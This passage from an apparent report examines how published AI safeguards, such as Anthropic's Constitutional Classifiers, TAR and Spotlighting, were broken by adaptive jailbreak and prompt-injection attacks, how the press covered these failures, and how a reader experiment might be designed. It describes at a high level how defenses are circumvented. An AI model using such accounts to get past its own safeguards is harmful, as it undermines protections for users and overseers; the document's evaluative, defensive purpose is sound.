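| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Two with clearly stated claims | 2 | 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known defenses of four different types | 12 | 12 |

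Nasr and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues as part of this record. Across the four studies in the table, 31 of 33 defenses failed, but 94% is not the failure rate of published defenses, let alone publicized ones. The studies cover different kinds of system, and "failed" can mean anything from substantially weakened to completely broken. The studies are also not independent, because Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, co-wrote all four.

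Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, counts more than 30 published defenses that he had broken. The post concerns a defense presented at one of the top computer-security conferences, whose developers claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits even if an attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. Readers could have rejected this claim without running an attack, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same gray square, and with ten digits to choose from, no method can identify more than about 10% of those squares correctly.

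The developers' replies also show why a re-test can be hard to finish. After Carlini reported a fault in their evaluation, they released new code with a component that the paper hadn't described. He broke that version too. He published his account after six weeks of emails. The developers then sent a third version, which he broke the same month. A reader who checked between a new release and the next break could have found a defense that its developers considered repaired. The TAR developers, by contrast, confirmed the main finding and put the correction in their paper.

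Carlini remarks that when an evaluation has obvious flaws, the defense is usually easy to break. That makes flawed papers attractive targets. Researchers who attack a defense and fail may also have less to publish, so sound defenses could be missing from the record. How much this matters depends on the strength of the selection:

$$\text{odds of failure in re-tests} = \text{odds of failure among all defenses} \times r$$

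where r is how many times likelier a breakable defense is than a sound one to end up in a published re-test. If half of all defenses are breakable and r is 10, then 10 out of every 11 re-tested defenses will fail. Twelve failures out of twelve would then happen about 32% of the time. A perfect record for the attackers is therefore compatible with a world in which half of all defenses are sound, provided the selection is that strong.

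These retests probably aren't strong evidence of how often published defenses fail in general. Nasr and colleagues say they chose defenses to cover a range of techniques, and Qi and colleagues picked their two partly because the developers had clearly described the attacker they had in mind. The 2018 study comes closest to a fixed sample, and seven of its nine defenses failed. But with only nine defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 97%, and the study covers only image defenses from one conference in one year. The record is good evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defense will perform against adaptive ones, but it doesn't give a percentage that a journalist could apply to the next announcement.

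These counts may not apply to publicized defenses. The twelve defenses in the 2025 study don't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Oxford's filtered models or North Carolina State's defense against model theft. Publicized defenses could be weaker than others, if bold claims attract reporters, or stronger, if large companies with money for testing get most of the coverage. None of these studies compared re-tested defenses that made the news with those that didn't.

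Some defenses have done better than others. Two of the nine in the 2018 study were not broken. Nasr and colleagues say that one approach from image recognition, in which the attacks keep adapting while the model trains, gives meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Attackers have beaten Constitutional Classifiers in some tests, but only with considerable effort. A defense that survived testing may have faced only a weak attack.

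### What a broken defense is still worth

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show whether a defense can be broken but not how hard it is to break. They would consider a defense insecure if a cluster of chips could break it in 24 hours. Needing that much computing power is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker but a trivial one for a government, so the same result can justify opposite decisions about whether to install the defense.

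If 1,000 people would misuse a chatbot when it took five minutes, but only 50 would when it took a day and some skill, a defense that added this difficulty would prevent 95% of the misuse, even if every determined attacker could beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they call limited but useful because they are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated attacks. MELON's results also fit the argument. Attackers who didn't know its design failed in 24% of cases, compared with 5% for those who did. Secrecy helped a little, but publishing the design removed most of the benefit.

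The argument is weaker when attackers share their work. Once somebody beats a defense, a thousand others may need only five minutes to copy the method. A company that runs its own model can respond by changing its filters or closing accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such option, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can recall a released model, and if one person removes the safeguard and uploads the result, later users don't have to defeat it. A defense that takes an attacker a day to beat is therefore more useful on a company's server than in a downloadable file.

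Qi and colleagues point out that people who fine-tune an open model for innocent purposes can weaken its refusals by accident. A defense that prevents this would be useful even if an expert could defeat it, and testing it wouldn't require an unlimited attacker. Its developers would only have to say that they had tested it only against accidental damage.

A defense can do harm by blocking legitimate requests or making a model less knowledgeable, and it can also do harm if people trust it too much. If a company releases a more dangerous model because it trusts a safeguard that stops only casual attackers, the safeguard may do more harm than good. The case for partial defenses therefore depends on developers and reporters describing them as partial.

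Deciding whether a defense is worth having requires knowing what it adds. The competition was well designed to measure this because the organizers ran each scenario with and without the defense. If attacks succeed 90% of the time with a defense and 95% without it, the defense adds little. If it raises the time needed for a successful attack from ten minutes to ten days, it may add a lot, even if every attack eventually succeeds with or without it.

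### What sample would give a failure rate

To find the true failure rate of publicized defenses, researchers would need a list of them. It could include every defense against jailbreaks, prompt injection or tampering that received a press release, a company announcement or a news story in a given year. The researchers would have to finish the list before attacking any defense on it, choose at random which defenses to test, and publish every result, including failed attacks.

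Testers would need to define failure in advance. For a study of overstatement, the natural definition is that the publicized claim is false. If the claim covers only attackers who can't see the filter's scores, the testers should respect that limit. If the claim is simply that a defense "blocks jailbreaks", they can fairly use a skilled adaptive attacker. The same defense could therefore pass or fail depending on how it was announced, which is appropriate because readers see the announcement and not the threat model in the paper. Also measuring how much time and money the defense adds to an attack would keep useful partial defenses from looking worthless.

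The sample would not have to be enormous. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

defenses from a long list. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is 96 if the true rate is near 50%, and about 35 if it is near 90%. If only 100 defenses received publicity that year, the usual correction for a short list reduces the 96 to about 49. That is still roughly four times the number in the 2025 study, which took 14 researchers and hundreds of competitors. A cheaper start would be to re-test everything that one outlet covered in one year, though the result would apply only to that outlet.

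Some defenses on the list would be impossible to test, because their developers release no code or forbid attacks on a commercial system. Leaving them out would bring selection back, since a company with a weak defense has more reason to refuse. Suppose the researchers draw 50 defenses, can't get access to 10, and break 32 of the other 40. The 80% failure rate among the tested defenses is tempting to report, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from

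$$\frac{32}{50} = 64\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{42}{50} = 84\%$$

before any allowance for chance. Even the lower figure assumes that the testers' successes are real, and the upper one assumes that they missed nothing in the eight defenses they failed to break. A better attacker the following year could raise both.

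## What the press reports when a defense fails

A re-test can correct a mistaken belief only among people who hear about it. In February 2025 many people read that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had withstood two months of attack. Within a week, participants in the public demonstration had beaten a newer version. Readers of the first stories could learn this only by going back to the page or coming across another article.

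### Updates and pages left as they were

After the first participant passed all eight levels of the demonstration, The Decoder (2025) put an update above its original story, which kept its date, so later readers saw the failure first. The update made the failure sound broader than it was by saying that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" protecting Anthropic's model, when the participant had got answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It also made the failure sound narrower than it was by saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a statement that was out of date four days later, when Anthropic published its results.

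In November 2026, SingularityHub's page on the classifiers still said that no one could crack them. That remains true of the prototype in the two-month bounty program, but the version in the demonstration was cracked. In May 2026, VentureBeat's story still said that the demonstration "went live today". In April 2026, a newsletter item, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, still said that Anthropic was hosting the demonstration, which had closed fourteen months earlier.

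Leaving an old story alone isn't necessarily bad practice. News organizations correct errors, but they usually treat a dated story as a record of what people knew that day, and few newsrooms have the staff to revisit everything. However, claims about security go out of date quickly, and search engines keep listing the page. A story stays true even after a successful attack if it said "nobody cracked the filter in a two-month test" rather than "nobody can crack the filter."

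The table follows three publicized defenses that were later broken. They are examples, not a representative sample, so the table can't show how often outlets follow up.

| Defense | First coverage | Later test | Follow-up by the same outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | The Decoder | Four participants or teams passed all eight levels, February 2025 | Update at the top of the story |
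| Constitutional Classifiers | SingularityHub | The same | Original claim still on the page in November 2026 |
| Constitutional Classifiers | VentureBeat | The same | "Went live today" still in the text in May 2026; otherwise not known |
| TAR, for open-weight models | WIRED | Repeated attacks restored most of the suppressed knowledge, December 2024 | Not known |
| NC State's defense against model theft | The Brighter Side | An adapted attack recovered the protected layer on six networks, 2026 | Not known |

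"Not known" doesn't mean there was no follow-up. An outlet may report a failure in a separate article, which helps new readers but may not reach people who read the original.

The coverage of Claude Fable 5's return in July 2026 was better in this respect. Poireault reported in the same article both the new classifier and the jailbreak that had made it necessary. The page's short description also mentions the earlier jailbreak, so someone who saw only a search preview would still learn that the previous safeguards had failed.

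### The record in medicine

Medical researchers have counted how often newspapers follow up on a finding that later research contradicts. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) tracked research until 2011 on the findings of the ten attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) studies that newspapers had covered most in the 1990s. Later work refuted three of the ten findings and strongly weakened four. Two held up, and one was never confirmed and looked unlikely.

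Newspapers published 223 articles on the ten famous studies and 57 on the 67 related studies, which included most of those that undermined the ten. Gonon and colleagues call this coverage "an almost complete amnesia", because only one newspaper article, in the *Washington Post*, told readers that later research had weakened a famous finding.

*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, found much the same. It started from 4,723 studies that linked diseases to risk factors or biological markers. Newspapers had covered 156 of them, and 53 of those were the first study of their question. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later failed to confirm 35 of the 53. Newspapers had run 234 articles on those 35 findings, but only four articles reported that one of them had not been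 confirmed.

All four articles concerned a 2003 study linking a gene to depression in people under stress, which had itself received 50 articles. Newspapers covered two later studies that confirmed the link but none of the eleven that failed to find it. The four articles appeared only after a leading journal published a meta-analysis. In another case, *The Globe and Mail* and the *Washington Post* covered both a finding about brain chemistry in ADHD and a later study that contradicted it, without mentioning the contradiction.

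Dumas-Mallet and colleagues searched only the month after each scientific publication, and Gonon and colleagues only about ten days, so both counts would miss a feature article that mentioned a refutation a year later. The two studies also share two authors and at least one case, so they aren't fully independent.

It's also doubtful that the figures carry over to AI defenses. A medical refutation is usually a null result, meaning that researchers looked for a link and didn't find it, and newspapers tend not to cover those. In the 2017 study, they covered none of the 174 first studies that reported one. A refuted AI defense is more newsworthy, because someone has done what the defense was supposed to prevent. On June 12, 2026, for example, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher had got past the new model's filters in under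 two days. Failures of well-known products probably get far more coverage than failed medical findings do. The medical pattern seems more likely to hold for academic defenses such as TAR, whose failure was reported in a technical paper about evaluation methods.

In AI security, the closest thing to a null result is a failed attack. If newspapers neglect failed attacks as they neglect null results in medicine, readers will hear when a defense is launched and when it is broken, but not when it survives a re-test, and will be too pessimistic about defenses. One exception is The Decoder's report that no prompt injection had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in its browser tests.

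Even a prompt correction may reach few of the people who saw the original claim. JPT's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, an extract from an essay written around 2019, describes an AI expert who praised a published interview with GPT-2, an early language model. The expert then learned that the interviewer had chosen each answer from five and posted a correction, but the original post spread about 75 times as widely. This is one person's post on one social network, and the essay's suggestion that other corrections do about as badly is a guess.

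### How universities publicize attacks

University press releases about research that breaks safeguards can also overstate how broadly a finding applies, just as releases about defenses do. In June 2026, Florida International University publicized a way to alter images so that a model that reads both images and text gives harmful answers. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, wrote that such a picture can act "like a skeleton key" on a business's AI agent. The underlying study, Mia and Amini (2025), *JaiLIP*, is much narrower.

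| Wording of the release | What Mia and Amini tested |
|---|---|
| A "skeleton key" for "your business's AI agent" | Two research models from 2023, with a separate image made for each |
| Small models used for "accounting or customer service" | Standard prompts for measuring toxic text, and 150 questions about transportation |
| "Microscopic" changes to the image | A similarity score of 0.474, where identical images score 1 |
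| Harmful responses "nearly doubled" | A rise from 33.7% to 69.2% on one model and from 28.0% to 66.4% on the other |
| The more flaws the team finds, "the quicker the AI will learn to repair them" | No defense |

The comparison to a skeleton key is fair if it means that one image works with many questions put to one model, but the study doesn't show that one image works on many models. The models' defenses were also weak to begin with. With an ordinary picture and no attack, about a third of the outputs already counted as toxic. An older attack had raised that figure to 64.0% on the first model, so the new method added about five percentage points.

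"Harmful" is also a broad word for these outputs. In the main test, an automatic scorer checked for content such as profanity and insults, and profanity was by far the most common specific kind. Another language model judged the answers to the transportation questions. The paper prints one sample answer, which advises the driver to "come to a complete stop" in response to a question about rolling through stop signs without the cameras noticing.

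The release is accurate in places. It says that the method works on "some" models, names the one used in its main example, and describes that model as intended for researchers and developers. "Nearly doubled" is, if anything, a slight understatement. The advice to limit who can use an AI system and what information it receives is sensible whatever the study shows. But a shop owner who reads the release will probably conclude that researchers have broken into the kind of software the shop uses, when they didn't test any software of that kind.

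The release ends with the reassurance that finding flaws will help the AI to repair them. But a developer has to make the repair, by building a defense and testing it. Mia and Amini suggest two possible defenses and leave building and testing them to future work.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign release *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* describes several new jailbreaks and reports the researchers' view that such work makes safeguards "more robust". It adds that the two countermeasures they offered reduced the attacks' success rates "to zero". The release omits the number of attempts and whether anyone adapted an attack to the countermeasures. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also started with rates near zero. A story about attacks can therefore overstate a defense's robustness, and readers may be less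 suspicious of the claim because the rest of the story is so critical of safeguards.

Developers do sometimes make the promised repair. The jailbreak of Fable 5 led Anthropic to build a new classifier against that technique. A press release could honestly promise such a repair if a developer had agreed to make it.

### Alarming stories can overstate too

Some journalism is pessimistic about safeguards. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian newspaper republished in May, calls the controls on many systems "more like suggestions than barriers". It cites researchers in Italy who got past the controls of 31 AI systems. It also quotes Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs the security company Gray Swan: "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort."

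The evidence from re-tests supports Fredrikson's sentence. The article as a whole is harder to check because it gives neither success rates nor the number of attempts. "31 AI systems" might mean that every system usually failed or that each failed once. The article also treats safeguards largely as one thing, although refusal training and a separate filter on a model's answers can differ greatly in strength. An Anthropic spokesperson makes this point in the article, saying of the company's layers of protection that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true, but an attacker may still get past several of them.

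Every outside expert the article quotes by name runs a company that sells AI security. The article discloses this, and the experts may well be right. But reporters who would discount a developer's praise for its own filter should treat a security vendor's warnings about other companies' filters with some of the same caution.

Headlines about a broken model can also overstate what happened. Europa Press reported in a headline that the attack on Fable 5 extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. The headline doesn't mention that Anthropic was disputing that same month what counts as a jailbreak of the model. The six checks for overstated defenses work equally well for overstated attacks.

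### Which way the coverage leans

No one seems to have counted how many stories about AI defenses are reassuring and how many are alarming. Researchers have measured the tone of AI news in general, and the results vary by country and method.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to label the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organizations, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that 33.1% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. The share was higher, at 40.8%, among North American articles that turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI.

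Other counts lean positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, leaving most neutral. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found 47% of 498 articles on AI in Danish companies positive. Good news is to be expected on that subject, since companies like to announce what they have adopted. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, sorted 3,560 articles by topic instead of tone. About two-thirds covered the economy or products, and about a quarter covered society, including elections and misuse.

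Scholars disagree about what such figures mean. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, argues that industry leads the coverage and that reporters often accept its claims. In a 2018 British study that Nielsen cites, nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Most of this evidence predates the boom that followed ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* presents a study that disputes that journalists have systematically hyped AI. It covered three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, still faults journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which Magalhães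 believes serves the technology companies.

None of this directly measures how much press coverage reassures readers about safeguards. Positive articles about new phones and negative ones about jobs have no bearing on whether a model's refusals hold up.

In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles on AI published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022. The coverage was cautious overall, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. Stories about new defenses often fit this description, because few outsiders have had a chance to test a defense by launch day. MIT Technology Review did the extra work of finding outside researchers to comment on Anthropic's classifiers. The articles in the study predate ChatGPT and weren't about defenses, so it is only a plausible guess that the result applies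 to stories about defenses.

If the guess is right, the press can lean toward alarm overall and still overstate how robust individual defenses are. Journalists favor stories about danger, conflict and the embarrassment of famous companies, and a successful jailbreak offers all three. That preference, along with the speed with which Fable 5's troubles made the news, is evidence against a general bias toward reassurance. But a launch story appears before there is any failure to report, and it relies on the people who know the defense best and have the most to gain from it.

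Later alarming coverage doesn't reliably correct the earlier claim, because many people who read the first story never see the second. Suppose that out of ten million news readers, 100,000 see a story about a new defense and 300,000 see a story about its failure. If the two audiences are independent, only 3% of the first group see the second story. People who follow AI news will tend to see both, so the real overlap should be larger. But even at 30%, 70,000 people would have seen only the first story.

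Alarming stories are also often too general to correct a specific claim. The May 2026 report doesn't mention Constitutional Classifiers, TAR or any other defense that got favorable headlines. A reader could agree that AI safeguards are weak and still believe that the defense they read about last year is an exception.

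## What the public believes about AI safeguards

Pollsters mostly ask about AI as a whole, so someone who thinks AI safeguards are generally weak but trusts the one defense they have read about would look like any other skeptic. Most Americans give wary answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The poll also covered the pace of development, and the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the exact shares. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had reported similar views from a Pew Research Center survey in February. Two summer surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and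 Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), focused more closely on safeguards.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 17–23 | 5,119 | Pace of AI development | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
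| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 17–23 | 5,119 | Confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none, 25% some, 8% quite a bit or a great deal |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Government regulation of AI so far | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Verasight | June 18–19 | 1,690 | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | 56% not familiar enough to say, 30% the US government, 14% Anthropic |

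The answers on pace are weak evidence about safeguards, because people can think AI is moving too fast when they are mainly worried about jobs or electricity bills. Confidence in companies is more relevant, since companies build most of the safeguards, and it is low in other polls too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 27% of Americans said they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and 76% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that businesses aren't transparent enough about their use of AI. But people can distrust a company's motives and still believe that its filter works.

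None of these questions asks whether existing safeguards work. Verasight's comes closest, and more than half the respondents said they didn't know enough to answer it. In the same survey, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that likely voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. That shows that people want safeguards, but not whether they think current ones work.

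Distrust doesn't keep everyone from using AI. In the Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies and 49% used chatbots. These shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must be in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Some of these users may trust a particular safeguard, while others may find the product useful enough to accept the risk.

Polls are also poor at showing what changed people's minds. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center (2026) they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But opinion on a specific subject can change a lot while general concern stays steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had put many of the same questions to mostly the same people in February and March. Over about four months, opposition to new data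 centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Opinion about a specific defense could likewise change without affecting the general figures. To find out whether news coverage causes such changes, researchers have to randomly assign what people read.

### What caveats do to readers

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested how caveats affect readers of health research news. They shortened press releases from the collection behind the 2014 study of exaggeration and presented them to online participants as news stories. Each participant read nine stories: three with no caveat, three ending with a general statement that more research was needed, and three that added a specific reason. Some participants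 rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100, and others rated how interesting the story was.

A general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and a specific one by about 19. The table gives the results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Effect on how confident or cautious the researchers seemed | Effect on interest |
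|---|---|---|
| Short stories, confidence rating | 0.90 (general caveat), 1.18 (specific); 83 people | 0.01 and 0.03; 81 people |
| Short stories, caution rating | 0.72 (general), 0.83 (specific); 99 people | Not measured |
| Short stories with a meaningless caveat | 0.21; 99 people | 0.15; 99 people |
| Complete press releases with their original caveats | 0.36; 98 people | 0.02; 100 people |

None of the effects of caveats on interest was statistically significant. Bott and colleagues pooled the interest ratings and found an effect size (d) of 0.05. The data were about ten times as likely if caveats had no effect as if they had one of a size typical in psychology. In the test with complete press releases, choosing a more appealing story raised interest by 10 points out of 100, while leaving out the caveat changed it by 0.2 points.

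The last row is probably the best guide to real news, since the texts were longer and press officers had written the caveats. The effect on perceived confidence was still clear but less than half as large as with the short stories. This test used only four press releases, and all the participants were 25 or younger.

The meaningless caveats are more troubling. Bott and colleagues wrote sentences that began with a phrase such as "one limitation" and continued with a technical detail that was not a limitation. Readers still thought the researchers were less confident. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. In stories about AI defenses, a vague caveat can also make the researchers sound careful without helping readers judge the defense. Aysu's remark in the North Carolina State release, that people will eventually find a way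 around security measures, may have had this effect.

Bott and colleagues asked readers how sure the researchers seemed, not whether the readers themselves believed the result or would act on it. The team expected caveats to affect readers' behavior too, but acknowledged that they hadn't tested this.

They also tested whether caveats put off journalists. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students read health press releases and marked the ones worth covering. Adding a caveat made no detectable difference to their choices. The students did cite caveats or the need for more research as a reason for rejecting a release 17 times when it had a caveat and 4 times when it didn't, but they cited appeal, audience size and novelty far more often. Students aren't editors, but the result fits the trial by Adams and colleagues, in which more cautious press releases got as much coverage as the others. A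 reporter who adds a sentence about adaptive attacks therefore probably loses few readers.

### What headlines about danger do

News can also change how dangerous AI seems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, which presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial, depending on the group. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

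Reading five headlines in a row about threats to humanity made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was fairly small and depended on the scale used. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, and 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. The third experiment also included a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

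Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Participants seemed to treat the two as separate subjects, and reading about one mostly didn't change their opinion of the other. This makes it more plausible that people could also judge one defense separately from AI in general.

The experiments provide less evidence about the effects of reassuring news. The headlines about AI's benefits came closest to it, but they weren't about safeguards, and the article gives coefficients only for the headlines about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but the article doesn't report those results, so it's unclear whether a change in perceived danger changes the policies people want.

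### Certificates and warning labels

A few experiments have tested assurances, though not about defenses against attacks. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 online participants to imagine investing an inheritance through their bank. One group had an automated advisor with no assurance. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the automated advisor, and a third read that it was formally verified, meaning it was mathematically proven to always take their preferences into account. A fourth group had a human advisor. Formal verification covers every possible input, so it is a far stronger assurance than a low attack success rate.

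Participants trusted the certified and verified advisors hardly any more than the one with no assurance. They appeared to invest more with the verified advisor (a median of €65,000 against €50,000), but Tausch and colleagues present this only as a description of the sample. Learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed then affected participants' trust much more than the assurance had.

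This is some evidence that publicity about defenses doesn't make people too trusting. If a mathematical proof barely changes how much people trust a product, a headline about a filter may not either. But the participants were reading about an imaginary bank, and results from other studies are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they didn't. It suggests that labels work best on systems people already find moderately trustworthy.

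Warnings have weak effects too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them and took their side. Some saw a label warning them about this tendency or its effects. The labels slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = 0.16 to 0.18) and in its performance (d = 0.11). The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, so only the drop in moral trust met their threshold. The labels did little to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice.

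In the investment study, people's stated trust hardly changed, though their behavior may have. In the chatbot study, stated trust changed a little, with hardly any change in behavior. An experiment on publicized defenses therefore shouldn't rely on stated trust.

### Applying this to stories about defenses

None of these experiments showed readers a claim about a defense and then measured what they believed about it, and perhaps no published study has done so. The existing results can still suggest what to expect, but they leave some large gaps.

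One gap is the size of the audience. Participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, while few people come across a story about prompt injection and fewer finish it. Suppose that 2% of adults read such a story, and that it raises the share of those readers who trust the defense by ten percentage points. The national share rises by

$$0.02 \times 10 = 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

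The Pew survey has a margin of error of 1.6 points. A pollster would need about a million respondents before the story and another million after it to detect a change of 0.2 points, so national polls will miss almost any such effect. An effect that small may not matter nationally, but it could matter a great deal if the 2% includes the people who choose software for hospitals, or officials who write rules for AI.

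The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, and small effects of a headline may be gone by the following week. Those effects may not fade evenly, though. Bott and colleagues note that people soon forget the wording of a text and remember its gist, so a reader could remember that a filter protects AI and forget that nobody had tried to get around it. They suggest putting the caution in the headline, so that readers remember it as part of the claim. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for AI defenses.

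It is also unclear how general distrust affects the way people read good news about AI safety. Skeptical readers may discount a company's announcement, which would limit the damage from overstatement, or they may treat the new defense as an exception. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a 2025 study of labels for AI-generated images, cites research showing that people can distrust a social media platform and still trust some of its functions. In the study itself, trust in the labels was fragile once the platform had mislabeled something. If trust in AI defenses is similar, news of a failure could quickly undo misplaced confidence among people who hear it.

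Confidence in a defense is sometimes justified. For example, someone who believes that a filter stops most casual attackers may be right. So to show that coverage misleads people, researchers have to compare what readers believe with what the defense can do.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

The stories should describe a real defense that has been tested against both a fixed list of attacks and attackers who adapted. One option is Spotlighting, a defense against prompt injection. Attacks on it succeeded as little as 1% of the time on one standard list, but more than 95% of the time in the 2025 re-test, where attackers adapted. Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups and write every story as if the re-test had not yet happened.

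| Group | Headline | Sentence on limits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "New method protects AI assistants from hidden commands" | None |
| 2 | The same | "The method has yet to face attackers who have studied it" |
| 3 | "Method stopped 99% of known attacks in one test" | None |
| 4 | The same as group 3 | The same as group 2 |
| 5 | An unrelated technology story | None |

Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 tasks an attacker would disrupt using only well-known attacks, and how many a skilled attacker would disrupt if they knew the method and could keep trying. Readers could not work out the second number from the story, but those who understood its limits would put it well above the first. The main outcome would be the gap between the two estimates. A meaningless caveat might raise both numbers by making readers more suspicious in general, but only an informative one should widen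 the gap. If the broad and narrow headlines produced the same gap, concern about headline wording would be largely misplaced, at least for readers who see the whole story.

The experiment should also put some money at stake. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, offers a precedent. The researchers told some participants how accurate an AI system had been in a test, paid bonuses, and recorded whether people switched their guesses after seeing its advice. Here, participants could choose whether an assistant protected by the method should handle a task for them while a skilled adaptive attacker targeted it. They would gain 20 cents for using the assistant and lose a dollar if the attack succeeded. For an estimated success rate p, the expected gain in dollars is

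$$0.20 - p$$

so using the assistant makes sense only to someone who puts the rate below 20%. At 95%, it loses 75 cents on average.

A few more questions could cover trust in AI companies and support for regulation. In a similar comparison in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public rated their support for an imaginary AI project described with safeguards, without them, or in a control version.

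Two weeks later, the researchers would ask for the same estimates again to see what had faded. Half the participants would then read a story about the re-test and answer once more, which would show how well a correction works on people who see it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.15 between two groups, the smallest effect that mattered in the chatbot study, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 700$$

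people. If 30% drop out before the second round, the researchers should start with 1,000 in each group, or 5,000 in all, slightly more than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. At the end they should give every participant the re-test results, since some will have spent two weeks believing a misleading headline about a real defense.

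## How claims about safeguards reach policymakers

Officials who make decisions about AI are too few to show up in a national poll. Unlike most readers, they can supplement the news by hearing directly from companies, asking government scientists to test a model, or consulting outside experts. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter questioning the US Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models, four members of Congress say they relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts". The department had more direct sources, including its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

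People who publish and test defenses also address officials. In a press release, Oxford described a study on filtered training data as timely for AI governance, and Qi and colleagues warned that vague claims about safeguards could mislead policymakers. It is much harder to establish whether such claims change officials' beliefs, and whether they do so through news coverage.

### How officials respond to evidence

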